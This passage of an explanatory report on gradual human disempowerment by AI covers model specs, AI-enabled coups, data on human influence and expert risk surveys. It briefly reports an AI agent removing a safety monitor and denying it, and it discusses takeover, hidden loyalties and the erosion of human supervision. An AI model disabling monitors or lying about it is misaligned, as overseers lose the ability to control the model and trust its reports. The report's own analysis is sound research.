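Relying on an AI's advice is also a problem, even without competition. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and that its own answers affect how quickly this happens. A safety check before launch might find that no single answer could do much harm, but this could be out of date a year later, when the user follows every answer without checking. The user may be better off if the advice is good, but someone who has stopped forming independent judgements is badly placed to notice when the advice changes.

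### What OpenAI's rule can achieve

In October 2026 OpenAI made human agency one of five core values in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the company revised the Spec as a whole because models that take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

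Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Spec's example of a user who wants to send an angry email. The model can point out that the user might regret it, but should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. The Spec applies the same principle to society, warning against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". It also requires models to support attempts to correct them or shut them down.

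A rule like this could slow the kind of dependence that *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* describes. An adviser that explains its reasons and presents alternatives gives people more practice at deciding for themselves. Since one company's models can reach very many people, even a modest effect on each might matter.

The rule to respect human agency would do much less about competition. If an airline freely chooses to replace its managers with AI, a model that helps is respecting the airline's agency. The managers lose influence, but they aren't the ones instructing the model. The rule is also easy to avoid. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. A customer who found the remaining rules inconvenient could switch to another AI company. If OpenAI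 refused such work to protect people's jobs, it would be overruling its customers' choices for the sake of human agency, and it would probably lose many of those customers.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the update, according to Constantin, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. So the premise of this debate, that AI does what people ask, is not yet assured.

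### Legal rights without leverage

People who no longer work could still own the machines and vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, proposes a type of company that AI would run for human owners. One objection is that such companies would hasten gradual disempowerment. The paper answers that the remedies will mostly be political, because people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI.

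They will certainly start with those powers, but the powers may not last if governments no longer need people's cooperation. History gives some reason for doubt. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896, but only about 1,300 by 1904, after the state had rewritten its constitution.

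Southern landowners depended on Black workers throughout the period, but this economic leverage did not protect the workers' right to vote once the national government stopped enforcing the law. The amendment stayed in the Constitution, however, and Congress used it as the basis for the Voting Rights Act of 1965. A neglected right can therefore be revived after decades, provided that someone with enough power wants to revive it.

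Obedient AI could help or harm voters, depending on what it is trained to obey. Police and officials have often broken the law because a powerful person bribed or frightened them. An AI system trained to follow the constitution might resist bribes and threats, which might make rights safer. But a system trained to follow whoever is in office would make it easier to ignore the constitution.

Even if courts protected property perfectly, owners who used their wealth for human purposes could lose economic influence to owners who did not. Suppose two people each own $1 million in shares. One spends some of the returns and sometimes overrules the AI managers for the sake of human employees, so this fortune grows by 5 per cent a year. The other leaves every decision to the AI and reinvests all the returns, so that fortune grows by 10 per cent a year. After 50 years, the first has about $11.5 million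 and the second about $117 million. The first owner's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to 9 per cent.

Still, the richer owner could start spending at any time. If obedient AI would carry out a sudden change of plan, that owner is still able to take control, even after getting out of the habit. To show that the loss would be permanent, Kulveit and colleagues would need a further cause, such as laws that change, owners who no longer understand what they own, or a state that takes the property. These are all possible, but none follows simply from letting machines do the work.

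### A few people in control

If AI obeys instructions, somebody has to give them. Many people therefore think a small group using obedient AI to rule everyone else is a more likely danger than humanity as a whole losing influence.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Past coups have needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp head of the German government. Civil servants refused to follow Kapp's orders, millions of workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days. Such refusals would matter much less to a leader with the robot army that Duvenaud describes.

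Davidson and colleagues say three things would increase the risk: AI systems loyal to an individual instead of an institution, loyalties that developers or others have hidden in a system, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable AI. They recommend rules against AI helping with coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and sharing capabilities among several groups that can monitor one another. A developer's rules for its AI seem more useful against coups than against competition, because few legitimate customers would leave a company for refusing to help overthrow the government.

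Making AI more obedient could increase this danger. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) concludes that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things people can, poses an unacceptably high risk whether or not it is aligned with its users. It may try to take over if it is misaligned, and some users may use it to cause a catastrophe if it is aligned with them. With luck, people could avoid both outcomes.

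For most people, losing influence to a dictator and losing it to a machine economy might feel much the same. But the two outcomes differ in ways that affect what to do about them:

| | Small group seizes power | Humanity gradually loses influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intention | Somebody plans it | Nobody needs to plan it |
| People still in charge | A few | None |
| Main defence | Divide control of AI among many groups | Agree on limits to competition |
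| Danger of that defence | More rivals under pressure to automate | A central authority that somebody could capture |

Defences against a coup conflict with defences against gradual disempowerment. Dividing AI among ten companies makes it harder for any one of them to seize a country, but gives all ten a reason to automate faster. A world authority that limited automation could stop this race, but it would also be a valuable target for anyone planning a coup. Guarding against both dangers would require an authority strong enough to enforce limits but with its own power divided, as constitutions divide power between parliaments and courts.

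Rule by a few people would probably carry a lower risk of extinction than a world in which no person had any say. Even a slight wish by the rulers to keep other people alive might be enough, as in Greenblatt's argument about AI. The rulers might still lose control, because those in rival states would face the same pressure to automate as rival airlines. Dictatorships have often softened after the dictator died, as Spain's did after Franco's death in 1975, but obedient AI could in principle keep enforcing a dead ruler's instructions. Nobody alive would then be in charge, and a coup would have led to the disempowerment of all of humanity.

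### Could it be a good outcome?

Some people doubt that losing control would be a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some versions could look like a utopia, where benevolent AI systems manage society well and people flourish. Humanity might also one day choose to leave the future to AI systems it considers worthy descendants.

The worry is that people could lose power in a way that few would endorse and no one decided on. The AI systems that replaced people might not be conscious, or fierce competition among digital agents might drive out most of what makes life worthwhile. A utopia that people couldn't leave would depend on its managers staying benevolent forever. Someone who thinks they probably would has reason to worry much less about gradual disempowerment, but still has reason to want people to keep the power to change their minds until they are sure.

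### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning those methods into useful products, and getting people and organisations to use them. Methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow, because companies have to reorganise their work and because mistakes in fields such as medicine can cause serious harm.

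Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is electricity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but factories took around 40 years to get the full benefit. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners also redesigned the building, the flow of work and the workers' training. They also cite a 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, although it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. AI use has grown since, so the survey is now better evidence of the gap between trying a technology and relying on it than of current reliance on AI.

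Slow adoption would give courts, unions and legislatures time to deal with one problem before the next arrived. But gradual disempowerment could take 40 years and still fit the theory. If AI could do nearly every job by 2035 and took 40 years to spread, most people's labour would lose its value by about 2075.

More importantly, Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about what people will be doing by then. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI: deciding what it should do, monitoring it and checking the results. They argue that companies want AI they can control because uncontrollable AI is bad for business. This is a substantive reply to Kulveit and colleagues, since people who did that work would keep a good deal of influence. But it depends on human supervision staying worth its cost. If supervisors mostly approved what they saw, and companies without them made just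 as few mistakes, competition would eliminate those jobs too, unless the law required them.

An economy can also change without existing organisations adapting. Many of the gains from electricity came from new factories built for electric motors from the start. Similarly, a new company with AI managers would have no old routines to abandon, and could grow while its older rivals were still reorganising. But nobody can found a competing tax office or supreme court, so people may keep control of the state for longer than they keep control of the economy. They could use that time to write rules for the economy, unless wealthy AI companies influenced the legislators first.

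### Resistance and interruption

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would let gradual disempowerment proceed smoothly. In his August 2026 critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts include plenty of feedback that worsens the process but none that slows it. He says they treat people as onlookers, when people actually interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back.

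He calls one possible result a *social singularity*, the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before that AI exists. Just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank, a widespread belief that machines are about to take over could lead to strikes, bans or revolts that prevent the takeover.

Past resistance has a mixed record. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the government sent in troops and made the offence punishable by death. Farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s also faced harsh punishment. But the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and Parliament extended the vote the next year. American screenwriters went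 on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than the Luddites were.

These successes happened while people still had leverage. The studios needed scripts, and Parliament feared a revolution that its soldiers might not have contained. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI-enhanced security forces would contain later revolts. If so, resistance has to come early, when most people may still enjoy cheaper goods and better services. Jedlička's mechanisms make early resistance more plausible, because people can react to expected losses as well as past ones.

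The critique shows that a smooth decline is unlikely, but it does not show that disempowerment is unlikely, since a process full of strikes, bans and reversals could still end in disempowerment. Jedlička accepts much of this, granting that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently. He does not estimate the probability of any of these paths.

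Jedlička's point about differences between countries may matter most. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and market regulation, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss.

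How reassuring this is depends on how the countries affect one another. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three has an independent 50 per cent chance of keeping people in charge. If one country keeping people in charge is enough to preserve human influence, and perhaps to help the others recover it, the chance of a worldwide loss is 12.5 per cent. But if one country that removes its limits would outgrow the others and force them to follow, the chance is 87.5 per cent. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether a country that keeps people in charge can remain rich and secure beside one that does not.

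## Measuring human influence in 2026

Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment as possible but, as EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out, gave no probability or timetable. If the process had already begun, it might be hard to notice, because cheaper services and wider use of AI assistants would look like ordinary progress. The best available data cover people's conversations with a chatbot, the division of income between workers and owners, and a few decisions that governments have formally let AI make, but none of them measure human influence directly.

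### What people hand over in conversation

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the first large study of whether AI assistants disempower their users. Two of its authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the 2025 paper. The team analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used Claude models to rate the conversations so that nobody had to read private chats.

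"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into caring less about nature, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

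A transcript seldom reveals what a person values, so the team mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They rated a conversation as severe if, for example, the AI confirmed a delusion or the user handed over decisions in many areas of life. They also looked for signs that harm had really occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written. The table combines their figures with one from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*:

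| Finding | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe potential to distort actions | About 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs of beliefs actually distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs of actions actually distorted | 0.018% |

The last two rates are fairly high compared with the first two because the team looked for actual harm in moderate cases as well as severe ones. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use.

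At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. But when cases are this rare, small rating errors matter. If the rating model wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and a "moderate" case marked "severe" would still count as within one level. The count probably also misses some cases, since people who regret taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

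The trend is more worrying than the rates, but harder to interpret. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations rated by users with a thumbs up or down, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. A shift towards more personal subjects doesn't explain all of the increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects. The increase might be explained by a change in who leaves ratings. Suppose 100 people leave ratings in a month, 50 of them because the AI made a basic mistake and five after a disempowering conversation. If better models reduce the ratings prompted by basic mistakes from 50 to 20, the share of disempowering conversations rises from 5 to about 7 per cent, even though their number hasn't changed.

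Users gave conversations with disempowerment potential better ratings than average. This held even for users who had come to believe something false, but not for those who regretted sending a message. A company that trained its models to earn good ratings could make the problem worse. The team tested this on 360 invented prompts, using a model that Anthropic had trained to judge which responses are helpful, honest and harmless. Picking the responses that scored best did little to change how often answers were disempowering. That is less alarming than the raw ratings, but it means ordinary training may not fix the problem.

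*Disempowerment patterns*, Anthropic's summary of the study, says AI's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases. The study can't show whether Claude leaves people more or less empowered on balance, because its rates count only possible harms. It also covers only one company's assistant, and because it looks at each conversation separately, it can't track whether a person becomes a little more dependent every month.

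### Dependent people and powerless societies

Someone who lets Claude write their break-up messages can still vote, and their employer still needs them at work. AI's effects on individuals may also cancel out. The rates in the study would be the same whether chatbots pushed two million voters towards one party, which could decide an election, or pushed a million towards each of two rival parties, which would hardly change the result.

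Society could also lose its influence even if nothing went wrong in any of these conversations. The researchers say that a person can be empowered, as they define it, in any situation, even in prison, by seeing it clearly and acting on their own values. By that standard, humanity would count as empowered if it understood its situation and acted on its values, even if it had no power to change that situation.

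The researchers' data give little support so far to their idea that AI-assisted work could drift away from human values. The lowest rates were in technical subjects such as software, where much paid work with AI takes place. But the sample included only consumer accounts, so a study of companies' own AI systems would be a better test.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* proposes a stricter measure, which in simplified form is:

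disempowerment = what the person could achieve alone − what they can expect to achieve with the AI

Both terms use the goals the person had at the start. If someone could reach 60 on some scale alone and 75 by following an AI's advice, their score is −15, and they have gained even if they never question the advice. If the advice leaves them at 45, their score is +15. The measure therefore doesn't treat all reliance as harmful. Similarly, *Who's in Charge?* doesn't count losing the ability to navigate by the stars as disempowerment if you have GPS. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without AI, although a trial could compare randomly assigned groups. The paper leaves for later work the case where the AI changes what the person wants, which is central to Kulveit's worry about culture.

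### The share of income that goes to workers

Economic data are more relevant to the 2025 paper, since Kulveit and colleagues think people's influence depends partly on the need for their labour. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income, which is all the income earned from production in the country. International Business Times (*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, December 2026) reported that 2026 was on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share was below half.

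A second measure has also fallen. According to *Modeling Ghost GDP*, labour's share of output in American businesses outside farming was 54.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This measure leaves out government and includes an estimate for the work of self-employed people, so its level isn't comparable with the 49.6 per cent.

Both records are consistent with AI replacing workers, but the decline is much older than modern AI. Pay and benefits were about 58 per cent of gross domestic income in 1970, and most of the fall since then came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists have offered several explanations:

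- **Cheaper equipment.** Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated in 2014 that falling prices for computers and machinery explained about half of a worldwide decline, because companies bought equipment in place of labour.
- **Trade.** Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin argued in 2013 that American companies had moved their most labour-intensive production abroad.
- **Dominant companies.** David Autor and colleagues found in 2020 that sales had shifted towards very profitable "superstar" firms, which spend a smaller share of their income on wages.
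- **Weaker unions.** Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argued in 2020 that workers had lost the bargaining power to claim a share of those profits.

AI could also lower workers' share of gross income without replacing any of them. Gross income includes the money needed to replace worn-out equipment, and AI chips go out of date quickly. Suppose a country earns 100, pays its workers 50 and needs 17 to replace equipment. Workers get 50 per cent of gross income and 60 per cent of what is left after replacing equipment. If the country then earns 4 more and spends it all on replacing chips, the workers' share of gross income falls to 48 per cent, but their pay and their share of what is left stay the same.

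HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) put unemployment at 4.0 per cent, well below its average since the Second World War, although hiring had stalled. This is strong evidence that AI had not yet made most American workers unnecessary, but weaker evidence about their bargaining power. If Duvenaud is right that cheap machines will limit what employers are willing to pay, wages could fall a long way while most people still had jobs.

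The labour share measures how income is split between workers and owners. The owners are people too, including retired people with pension funds, so the measure does not separate people from machines. A falling share may mean that some people are gaining influence at the expense of others, which is a serious problem but not the same as gradual disempowerment. It would be better evidence for gradual disempowerment if the owners were also losing influence over how companies used the money.

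Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive growth driven by AI, in which human labour would become an ever smaller part of production. In mid-2026 the lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". It left out some obvious indicators because they are hard to interpret or measure. The ratio of capital to output, for instance, might rise as companies bought machines, then fall once those machines produced much more. The lab updates its results every month, which should help to distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one. But gradual disempowerment doesn't require explosive growth, so the absence of such growth is only mildly reassuring.

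### Utah's prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how supervision loosens in stages:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
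2. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

This transfers authority to the AI, because after the first 100 patients its decisions take effect before any physician has seen them. But it falls far short of what Sienicki and Sienicki call permanent disempowerment, since the state could end the pilot and doctors in the state still treat acne.

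Reversing the change would get harder as the AI took on more of the work. If people in a state needed 10,000 acne prescriptions a month and AI wrote 1,000 of them, doctors would have to write 11 per cent more than before if the state switched it off. If AI wrote 9,000, they would have to write ten times as many. By then the state might also have fewer doctors with recent practice.

Physicians who check only a sample of an AI's prescriptions can still keep control if they can recognise a mistake and have the power to stop the system. The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake in one prescription out of 200. A physician who checked the first 100 would have only a 39 per cent chance of coming across one, but checking 20 a week for a year would almost certainly turn up several.

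It is uncertain whether people can keep supervising AI well. EconoTimes describes an April 2026 MIT report on more than 20 companies, where workers using AI spent more time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The report found no consistent change in the skills workers needed. But Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in August that people repeatedly asked to approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills needed for supervision. An employer could test this by inserting known errors into the work and counting how many the supervisors catch.

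### Proposed indicators

In a 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues call for researchers to track AI's share of economic output, its part in major corporate decisions, how much cultural content it produces and how far governments and courts use it. A small website, *Tracking AI Influence*, already gathers figures of this kind. These figures are useful, but they measure AI's activity, which could keep growing while people kept full control of it. The paper also does not specify how high any of the figures would have to go before someone should act.

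RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* describes three ways people can lose the power to decide. Fewer people may take part in decisions, AI systems may gain a share of the decision-making power, or AI may control which options reach the people who decide. At the end of the process, a single smallest group can settle every choice.

An invented example shows how quickly the first two could take effect. Nine people sit on a board that decides by majority, so any five of them can settle a matter, and there are 126 different groups of five. The company then replaces members with AI systems, one at a time:

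| People left on the board | Groups of five people who can outvote everyone else |
| --- | --- |
| 9 | 126 |
| 8 | 56 |
| 7 | 21 |
| 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |

When five members of a nine-member board are human, humans still have a majority, but only if all five agree. Someone who tracked just the number of human seats would see a steady decline and might miss how little room for disagreement remained. Neither the number of seats nor the room for disagreement would show who controls the options. If an AI chose which three of 30 proposals the board saw, all nine members could be human and still have little say.

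Political scientists measure the public's influence on governments by comparing what the public wants with what governments do. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page did this in 2014 for 1,779 policy questions in the United States and concluded that average citizens had almost no independent influence once the views of the rich and of organised interests were taken into account. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich usually want the same things, and that the middle class wins nearly half the time when the two disagree. An index of human influence will face the same dispute. It will also need a baseline from before AI, or people may blame AI for a lack of influence that is decades old.

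Work on these measures is at an early stage. In October 2026 CBS News reported that researchers think the time to prepare is now. It interviewed Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve evaluates the role of robots in the workplace. *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Chooi puts gradual disempowerment at the top of a list of worries and thinks that solving it will take the whole of society. Robots are worth monitoring because, as long as people do most physical work, they can halt an economy by refusing to do it. Deger Turan and others were working on a more ambitious project, the Gradual Disempowerment Index.

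### Readings for and against

Some results would make gradual disempowerment more likely, and others less:

| Measure | Evidence for | Evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wages | Pay falls for years in most occupations while output grows, especially where companies use AI most | Pay rises along with output as AI spreads |
| Ownership | Shareholders can no longer change what AI-run companies do | Owners redirect companies when they choose to |
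| Supervision | Supervisors catch fewer planted errors each year | They keep catching errors, and managers act on what they find |
| Government | Policy follows public opinion less closely as the state relies less on taxes from wages | Policy follows opinion as closely as before |
| Beliefs | People who use the same assistant drift towards the same views | Effects are small or cancel out |

A decline in any one measure of human influence could have another cause. Wages fall in recessions, and governments ignored voters long before AI. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis would gain much more support if several measures worsened together, starting in the places that automated earliest. Researchers should also say in advance how large a change would count as evidence. Otherwise, supporters could treat every bad year as the start of the process, and critics could dismiss each one as temporary.

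Good wages or living standards would not yet be strong evidence against the hypothesis, because Duvenaud expects life to be very good at first. Attempts to take authority back from AI are more informative at this stage. If Utah suspended its prescribing AI for a month and doctors treated the patients with only a short delay, that would be direct evidence that the delegation was reversible. If a government voted to remove AI from an essential service, with public support, and still couldn't after several years of trying, that would be a much more serious warning than a labour share below 50 per cent.

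## Expert estimates of extinction and of disempowerment

Nobody can yet measure a permanent loss of human influence, so most public estimates of the risks from AI come from asking people what they expect. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists p(doom) values from below 0.01 per cent, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some of it arises because people have different outcomes in mind. Christiano's 46 per cent covers every irreversibly bad future, and the 10 to 25 per cent given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was for a catastrophic outcome, according to Axios. Neither is an estimate of extinction, so ranking them against extinction estimates is not very informative.

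### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, it had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

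As Clancy (2024) explains in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts with people of their own type, then in mixed groups, and finally saw what other groups had written. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, and typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

The organisers could offer prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, but they could not reward a correct prediction of extinction. They therefore also paid participants for predicting one another's answers and for writing persuasive explanations. The first incentive encourages participants to take other views seriously, but it improves a forecast only if the other participants are roughly right.

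The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 per cent and the chance of extinction at 6 per cent. The median superforecaster put them at 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The table breaks these estimates down by cause. Its last column divides each extinction estimate by the matching catastrophe estimate, which shows roughly how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to lead to extinction.

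| Cause | Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biology experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |

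The two groups disagreed about AI mainly over how likely a catastrophe was. They had similar views on how likely an AI catastrophe was to cause human extinction, and both thought extinction much more likely after one than after a nuclear war. For engineered pathogens, their estimates differed a hundredfold on extinction but only about fourfold on catastrophe. However, the experts' pathogen estimates come from a survey after the tournament that only seven of them completed, so one or two different answers could have changed the median a lot.

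Clancy's estimates of the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction come from dividing each group's implied yearly chance of extinction by its yearly chance of a pandemic that kills more than 1 per cent of humanity:

- **Superforecasters:** 0.00016% ÷ 0.08% = 0.2%
- **Experts:** 0.02286% ÷ 0.58% = 3.9%

The experts' figure depends on how it is calculated. They gave a 10.25 per cent chance of such a pandemic by 2100 and a 1 per cent chance of extinction, and dividing the second by the first gives nearly 10 per cent. Clancy's answer is lower because he assumed that the high rate of pandemics he inferred for the late 2030s and 2040s would last all century, whereas the experts' answers implied that it would fall after 2050. His assumption means more pandemics in total, so each one accounts for less of the extinction risk. For superforecasters, the two methods give almost the same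 answer.

The tournament did not ask about disempowerment, despite having "existential risk" in its name. If AI took permanent control of the world in 2060 without killing anyone, that would count as a safe outcome in every forecast in the table.

### Which group to believe

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war, which could reflect a general belief that the world is fragile rather than separate knowledge about each danger.

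In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of argument changed few participants' minds. They think this makes sense if participants were mostly looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The tournament's short-range questions were meant to help readers decide which side to trust more about 2100 by showing whether either was better at predicting 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the first 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk.

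Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction therefore rests partly on an expectation of slow progress that has already proved wrong. When the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume that AI would match people or transform the economy by 2070, their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 more than quadrupled, to about 1 per cent. That is still a third of the experts' figure, so expectations about the speed of progress explain only part of the disagreement.

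The Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. This gap is bigger than in the tournament, but the Institute chose participants for their disagreement and asked about a broader outcome than extinction.

### Surveys of AI researchers

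The most widely quoted figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading venues. The main question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high answers.

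Answers to this question don't separate the chance of extinction from the chance of disempowerment. A researcher could answer 30 per cent because they thought people might be powerless but comfortable in 2200, or because they thought everybody might be dead. Yet people often report the results as if they were about extinction alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, uses "extinction risk" to describe the mean answer of 14.4 per cent to a version of the question with a 100-year limit.

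The wording also affected the answers in ways that are hard to justify. A third version asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10 per cent, twice that for the main question, even though any such disaster would also count under the main question and so can't be more likely. Grace and colleagues gave the versions to different researchers, so no individual contradicted themselves, but mentioning a loss of control seems to have made disaster feel more likely. The results on timing were even stranger. Researchers gave even odds that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same odds for every *occupation* only by 2116.

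The results also depend on who answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Grace's team invited about 20,000 researchers, so roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought the questions took an existential threat for granted. If others declined for the same reason, the results are too high. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, so some low answers may come from people who have barely considered the arguments.

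People who choose to attend a debate about AI risk can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before anyone had spoken at a public event at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a slightly altered version of the main question was 50.5 per cent.

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them, and concludes that existential risk was not their chief concern. This doesn't contradict Grace and colleagues, because someone can give extinction or disempowerment a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about fraud or surveillance, which are already happening.

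### A newer panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has more recent estimates, which the Institute collected from a panel of experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of humanity, the answers depended on how fast AI advanced:

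| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same experts thus thought a serious AI accident by 2050 was more likely than not, but a catastrophe on the tournament's scale by that date was very unlikely. Separating the scenarios is an improvement because two people who agree about how dangerous powerful AI would be may answer an ordinary survey differently if they disagree about when it will arrive. This question removes much of that difference.

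But even the 10 per cent figure is not an estimate of extinction, since an event that killed exactly a tenth of humanity would leave about 7.4 billion survivors. If a fifth of AI catastrophes ended in extinction, close to the ratio in the 2022 tournament, the experts' forecast would imply about a 2 per cent chance of extinction in the rapid scenario.

### September 2026

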